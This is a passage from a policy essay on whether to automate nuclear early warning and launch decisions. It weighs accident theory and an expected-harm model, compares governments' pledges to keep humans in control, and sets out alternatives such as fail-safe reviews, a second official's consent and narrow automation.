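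Mathematical proof can establish more than testing can, and proof tools have improved greatly since the 1990s. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. A Soviet warning program could have met its specification and still reported sunlight on clouds as missiles.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

The calculations so far assume that a safeguard either works or fails. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a safeguard can also cause an accident. He focused on systems that are complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that their parts can interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand, and tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little time to intervene. Perrow thought serious accidents in such systems were rare but unavoidable, and that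 extra safety devices could make them more likely by adding complexity.

Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Hayes (2018) summarizes several of Sagan's cases in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States hurriedly turned radars toward Cuba to provide extra warning. On October 28, 1962, operators at one of these radars, in New Jersey, were running a software test that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite appeared on the screen. They reported an attack. Other radars that could have checked the report were not working, and nobody had told the operators to expect a satellite. The alarm ended when no explosion followed.

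A safeguard also caused the 1968 accident near Thule, in Greenland. American bombers patrolled there partly to confirm that the warning radar was still intact, as one crew had done during the false alarm of 1961. One of these bombers crashed with four hydrogen bombs aboard. There was no nuclear explosion, but one might have destroyed the radar and looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

Ashton Carter wrote in 1987 that the warning system's sensors normally produced conflicting data because they were not precise enough to agree. According to Hayes's summary, Carter thought that better sensors with fewer outages could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but that too many overlapping sensors might increase both. An algorithm that combines the data might help officers reconcile the conflicts, but it would add another component that could fail.

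The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but designers also make mistakes, which become part of the machine. They leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, usually the rare and difficult cases. The operator gets less practice and has to watch a machine that almost never needs correcting, which people do badly. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need the fewest interventions, may require the greatest investment in training. A government that automated early warning to save on skilled officers could therefore end up with people unable to correct the machine.

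Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. They attributed this to leaders who put safety first, constant training, overlapping checks, and people with the authority to act when they see a problem. Hayes notes that someone of this school would point to the committed leadership, redundant sensors and personnel screening in American nuclear command, and to there still being time to recover from near misses.

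The historical record does not settle the dispute. When officers stop a false alarm, one school sees evidence that the organization works, while the other sees a near-accident. Even after 66 years without a mistaken launch, the 3/*n* limit is too loose to rule out either view. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the nuclear cases better, but he chose to study near misses and had no comparable record of routine successes.

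The two schools agree more about automation than about history. Both value time to recover from errors. An automatic launch system would remove that time, while software that resolved false signals sooner would increase it.

### When automation lowers the expected harm

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models the work of intelligence analysts, treats the timing of a warning as a balance between the risk of a false alert and the risk of a missed attack. The same balance gives a condition for automating a step. Let

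- *f* be the number of serious false alarms a year, and *a* the number of real attacks;
- *w* be the chance that people act on a false alarm, and *w′* the chance that the machine does;
- *m* be the chance that people miss a real attack or fail to answer it, and *m′* the chance that the machine does;
- *F* be the harm from acting on a false alarm, and *M* the extra harm from failing to answer a real attack;
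- *N* be the expected yearly harm from new failures that the machine adds, such as sabotage of its software.

The expected yearly harm is *fwF* + *amM* with people and *fw′F* + *am′M* + *N* with the machine. Automation lowers it only if

*f*(*w* − *w′*)*F* + *a*(*m* − *m′*)*M* > *N*.

A machine that is worse on one kind of error can still pass if it is sufficiently better on the other. But in the starting case, false alarms are 100 times as common as attacks. If *F* and *M* are equal, a machine that cut the share of attacks missed by 20 percentage points could act on at most 0.2 percentage points more of the false alarms and still pass, even if it added no new failures.

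The next table compares hypothetical machines with people who act on 1 percent of false alarms and miss 10 percent of attacks. It treats both errors as equally harmful and sets *N* at zero. One unit of harm is one ten-thousandth of the harm from a mistaken launch. The crisis column uses the month with a 1 in 20 chance of attack and the higher rate of false alarms.

| Who or what acts | Acts on false alarms | Misses attacks | Harm in a calm year | Harm in a crisis month |
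|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1% | 10% | 11 | 58 |
| Machine that launches on every alarm | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 838 |
| Machine with half as many errors of both kinds | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5 | 29 |
| Aggressive machine | 2% | 0% | 20 | 17 |
| Cautious machine | 0.1% | 50% | 6 | 251 |

Launching on every alarm is the worst choice in both columns. The aggressive machine does worse than people in calm times but better in a crisis, while the cautious machine does better in calm times but worse in a crisis. Which machine is safer depends on how likely an attack is, so a single test score could not show it.

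The comparison also depends on *M*. If enough submarines survive to retaliate, the destruction from the attack happens whether or not the country launches within minutes, so *M* covers only the additional harm from failing to launch and may be much smaller than *F*. If *M* is a tenth of *F*, the aggressive machine loses its advantage in the crisis too, with a harm of 17 compared with 13 for people.

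Even the machine with half as many errors could fail the test because of *N*. In a calm year, it would prevent an expected 0.00055 mistaken launches, but a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that a hidden fault or an intruder caused a launch would add 0.001. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 5,500 years of operation without such a launch to show that the added risk was smaller than the reduction.

Supporters of a dead hand could reply that the condition omits deterrence, since an adversary who expects certain retaliation may never attack. If the machine prevented every attack, it would prevent one in 1,000 years in the starting case. If an attack is as harmful as a mistaken launch, acting on one more false alarm in every hundred would cancel that benefit by causing one mistaken launch in 1,000 years. Deterrence would matter more if attacks were much more likely, but the machine would still need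 to reject nearly every false alarm.

The condition is much easier to meet at steps where a false alarm does little harm, such as scanning missiles at a weapons store. *F* is tiny compared with *M* there, so even a scanner with frequent false alarms could be worth having.

The measurements needed to compare human and machine error in the launch decision do not appear to be public, if they exist. Hayes notes that Strategic Command's 2020 testing instruction has no measures for artificial intelligence, and recommends adding false positive and false negative rates, resistance to deception, and the time that people and software take to work together. The command may have revised the instruction since.

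## Official policy and the alternatives to automation

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, although none has published error rates for the people or the machines. Most of these promises are about a sentence long, so a word or two can determine which steps of command and control they cover.

### American policy and law

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This was the broadest American commitment to human control. The word "informing" extends it beyond the crews who carry out the order to the warning officers and advisers who tell the president what is happening.

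Congress chose narrower language. In July 2024 Senator Edward Markey proposed adding nearly the same words to the annual defense act, in an amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2024), but the Senate did not adopt it. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, instead says that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", how weapons function, or how crews confirm that a message comes from a proper authority. It omits the word "informing" and describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient.

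*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, says the provision ensures that final authorization stays under human control. The provision's text is weaker than that, because it says what AI "should not" do and sets no test or penalty. A dead hand would be hard to reconcile with it, though a supporter could argue that switching the system on is itself the positive human action.

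Congress may adopt a firmer rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the committee did not include a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

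The draft would also require military AI systems to let operators intervene and to record how they select targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. A similar log for nuclear warning software would be valuable, since NORAD kept no records of its false messages before June 1980. The Pentagon's testing office would check whether the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

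A president can change policy more easily than law. In October 2024 Biden issued a memorandum that barred using AI to bypass launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* reports that the Trump administration has since decided against a full nuclear posture review and that the Pentagon is reviewing its strategy internally. It is therefore unclear how far the 2022 promise about "informing" still guides policy.

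### Britain, France, China and Russia

Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. That phrase establishes who is in charge but doesn't specify which steps a person must perform. The same year, Britain, France and the United States jointly told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep people involved in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. On paper, the French and British commitments are as broad as the American one.

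China joined them on a narrower point in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that both leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, China's official summary of the meeting included the same point.

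Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the statement a valuable first step that still needs much work. Compliance is difficult to verify because satellite images can reveal the number of missile silos but cannot show whether an officer or a program assessed a warning. The statement also came without a definition of control, so each government can decide for itself whether it is complying.

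Russia has made no comparable public commitment that other governments could hold it to. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, its diplomats have accepted that human control is important but insisted that each state should decide how to exercise it. Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter exists but have not said whether an officer must approve a launch. Their silence does not show that Russia has automated the decision.

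Votes at the United Nations are a poor guide to what governments do with their own weapons. In December 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against a nonbinding General Assembly resolution on military AI in general. A year later the Assembly adopted another nonbinding resolution, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, and both Russia and the United States opposed it. The United States already had a policy of human control, so it was not rejecting that principle when it voted no.

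### The Shenzhen talks

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. In an interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or "SI". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying both that people would be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI would not be autonomous in "major military actions". If the agreement covers only major actions, software could still choose targets within an operation that a person had approved.

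Other accounts are vaguer. Trump said the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said they should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

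Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, although a nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action. He also spoke of people being "involved", which is a lower standard than control, because an officer who approves whatever the software recommends is still involved. The 2024 statement remains the clearer commitment on nuclear weapons, because the White House published its wording and China's summary matched it.

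### What the promises leave open

The following table compares four of the commitments by the steps they cover.

| Step | US policy, 2022 | US law, fiscal 2025 | Biden–Xi, 2024 | Nuclear ban in Senate draft, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and assessing an attack | A person takes part in critical actions | AI welcome, with care | Not covered | Not covered |
| Recommending a response | A person takes part in critical actions | No specific rule | Not covered | Not covered |
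| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | President decides | Assumes the president decides | Human control | AI may not decide |
| Sending and carrying out the order | A person takes part in critical actions | Human action required; AI must not weaken message checks | Not covered | Not covered, unless it involves a decision to launch |

Only the 2022 policy and the matching British and French statement cover the steps before the decision. Even in these, "in the loop" could mean anything from an analyst who studies the raw sensor data to one who forwards a computer's conclusion. Experiments on automated advice suggest that this difference matters, because many people followed wrong instructions that they could have checked.

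Under all four commitments, a president could order a launch after hearing a false assessment and a recommendation to act on it, both produced by software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that human authority over launch is necessary but, for this reason, not sufficient. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it, doubts that human control is meaningful if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that leaders need AI to keep up. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards".

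One possible safeguard is a rule that officers must see the sensor readings as well as the software's conclusion, as they could on NORAD's boards in June 1980. A government could adopt this rule on its own. Other countries could not verify it, but the rule would not need their trust to provide its main benefit, which is a better chance of catching a false alarm.

### How much AI is in use

The public knows little about how much nuclear command uses AI, and official statements are hard to interpret. In October 2024 the head of Strategic Command said that AI provided "decision advantage" and might help integrate conventional and nuclear forces. In March 2026 the current commander said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help staff interpret large amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quoted both in a speech that the Arms Control Association published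 as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

In June 2026, by contrast, Scharre and Depp wrote that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They said work was continuing on cybersecurity for the nuclear command network.

These descriptions may both be right. The commander was talking about building an "AI-first" workforce, and staff can use AI to sort data every day without connecting it to a warning display or a launch order. Neither commander's statement names a warning or launch system that relies on AI. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2026 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2025) reports that in 2025 the House Armed Services Committee asked the defense secretary to report by the end of that year on plans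 to integrate AI into nuclear command. The request suggests that Congress also wanted clearer information.

Kimball and Williams are more worried than Scharre and Depp. Kimball fears that faster processing will weaken oversight of both the war plans and the final decision. Williams writes that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the "nuclear enterprise", and expects it to influence how leaders interpret warnings. However, her examples come mostly from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. They show what AI can do for a military, and that nuclear commanders may receive intelligence it has shaped, but they do not show that AI is assessing nuclear warnings.

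### Other ways to reduce human failure

A government worried about unreliable people has alternatives to giving a machine the decision.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Better staffing, testing and leadership | Cheating, burnout and poor skills among crews and guards | Pay, extra staff and years of senior attention |
| Fail-safe reviews | Hidden faults and safeguards that fail together | Expert time, and outsiders' access to secrets |
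| A second official's consent | A reckless or incapacitated president | Delay, or a valid order that fails |
| No reliance on launch under attack | A rushed decision based on a false alarm | Possible loss of the silo missiles in a real attack |
| Narrow automation | Skipped checks, inattention and mistakes in messages | Equipment, upkeep and new software faults |

### Staffing, testing and leadership since 2014

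After the cheating scandal at Malmstrom, the Air Force changed the monthly tests to pass or fail, so officers gained nothing by raising a 92 to a 100. It also introduced extra pay for missile duty and a longer career path for launch officers, and put a four-star general in charge of its nuclear forces. These changes match the problems the 2014 reviews found.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the rewrite of the Air Force's screening rules followed an internal study from 2012 and a further review by the Pentagon's acquisition office. The rewrite came a month after the scandal broke but did not begin as a response to it.

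Nobody has published good evidence on whether the reforms reduced misconduct. In 2017 the GAO recommended that the Pentagon keep better track of whether each change was working and whether it had created new risks. Completed recommendations are easy to count, but the count does not show that crews have become more competent or honest. Guards at F.E. Warren were taking LSD in 2015 and 2016, after the main reforms had begun, and witnesses to the 2025 shooting there lied to investigators. These cases show that the reforms did not end misconduct, but it may have become rarer.

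A useful test would repeat the 2013 burnout survey at all three missile bases, with far more launch officers than the original 13, and compare the answers with error rates in exercises. Without such a test, the case for these reforms rests mostly on common sense. The main objection to them is that they depend on leaders staying interested. The Air Force made reforms after the 2007 flight from Minot, but the inspections it added helped create the pressure behind the cheating. Better management of crews would also not reduce the risk of a president believing a false alarm.

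### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regular examination of whether a country's nuclear systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, led such a review in the early 1990s. The Navy later fitted its missile submarines with locks that need a code from outside the vessel, which closed a gap in negative control.

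The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out new reviews that cover AI. Williams argues that reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, or that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. She also points out that most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

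Reviews are well suited to finding common-cause failures, because someone has to look across the whole network to notice that two supposedly separate warning channels use the same software or the same cable. A country can also review its own systems without waiting for a treaty or showing a rival its secrets. But reviewers need wide access, which officials have reasons to limit. Secrecy also makes it hard for anyone else to tell whether the government acted on the findings.

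Reviewers can also overlook problems, as the Defense Science Board did when it praised the missile force while officers at Malmstrom were cheating. A software company can update a model several times between reviews, a difficulty that Kirkpatrick's panel did not face to the same degree. A government would therefore need to require a new check whenever a significant change reached a nuclear system.

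### A second official's consent

The two-person rule covers launch crews and technicians but not the president. In 2018 Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, proposed a partial remedy for cases where the United States would use nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. This would address the risk of an impulsive or impaired president, whom neither the Personnel Reliability Program nor automating launch crews would stop.

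A rule that required the consent of one named official would block valid orders whenever that official could not be reached in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any given official is available in nine emergencies out of ten. The rule would then block one valid order in ten. If either of two officials could consent, and their availability were independent, it would block one in 100. However, a strike on Washington could make both unavailable at once, so at least one of them would have to be elsewhere.

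Limiting the rule to first use avoids most of this problem, because the president could still respond alone to an attack. But the rule might then fail to prevent a launch based on a false alarm, since a president who believed the warning would see the launch as a response to an attack. To cover false alarms, the rule would have to apply to any launch ordered before an enemy weapon had exploded, when there are only minutes to find the second official.

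The objection that delay would weaken deterrence applies less to first use, because the president chooses the timing. A check by the defense secretary and attorney general may not be very independent, since the president appoints both and can dismiss them. Involving congressional leaders would make the check more independent but harder to carry out quickly and in secret.

### More time to decide

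Leaders would face less pressure if they planned to wait until an attack had landed before responding. In 2013 Barack Obama directed the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, but kept the capability. Going further would mean removing launch under attack from the prepared options and exercises. A public declaration would not be enough, since Cold War crews rehearsed it whatever the official policy was.

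In the model by Barrett and colleagues, waiting an hour instead of three minutes would cut the share of false submarine-launch signals still unresolved from about 40 percent to less than one in 10 million. The formula is least trustworthy at such extremes, but a large improvement is plausible without it, because after an hour the warheads would either have exploded or failed to appear.

If the United States kept its silo missiles in place during an alarm, it might lose them, but submarines at sea could still retaliate. The fiscal 2026 defense act made permanent a minimum of 400 deployed missiles and 450 launch facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* That law would be an obstacle to retiring the missiles, but not to holding them in their silos during an alarm.

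Lowther raised the more serious objection that an attack might destroy the president or the links to the submarines before an order got through. A government that gave up launch under attack would therefore need to spend more on mobile command posts, backup communications and a clear succession. Unlike a dead hand, these would also be useful if the first warning were false.

### Automating routine work

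Some tasks that people sometimes get wrong are good candidates for automation because a machine's mistake would do little harm and be easy to check. For example, machines could scan missiles at a weapons store. Cameras can watch a fence overnight, when a bored guard might miss something, though a guard still has to respond. A program could also compare each outgoing message with its label before transmission and stop an exercise order from going out as a real one.

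Most of this needs only simple software with fixed rules, which is easier to test. Message checking requires the most caution, because a program that wrongly blocked a valid order would weaken positive control. A program that flagged suspect orders and let two officers override the warning would be safer.

A more ambitious use is to look for faults in the warning system itself. Agahi describes software that checks sensor readings for unusual patterns and alerts operators when a sensor may be malfunctioning. This would address a common source of past false alarms. The software would also have to monitor the communication lines, because in the June 1980 false alarm the sensors were working and the faulty chip was in the equipment that passed on NORAD's reports.

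The main objection to narrow automation is that it may influence decisions beyond its intended task. Software that reports a broken sensor gives officers a reason to dismiss that sensor's readings, but in a real attack, jamming or the first explosions could cause the unusual readings. If officers learn to ignore any sensor that the software flags, a tool meant to prevent false alarms could cause them to miss an attack.
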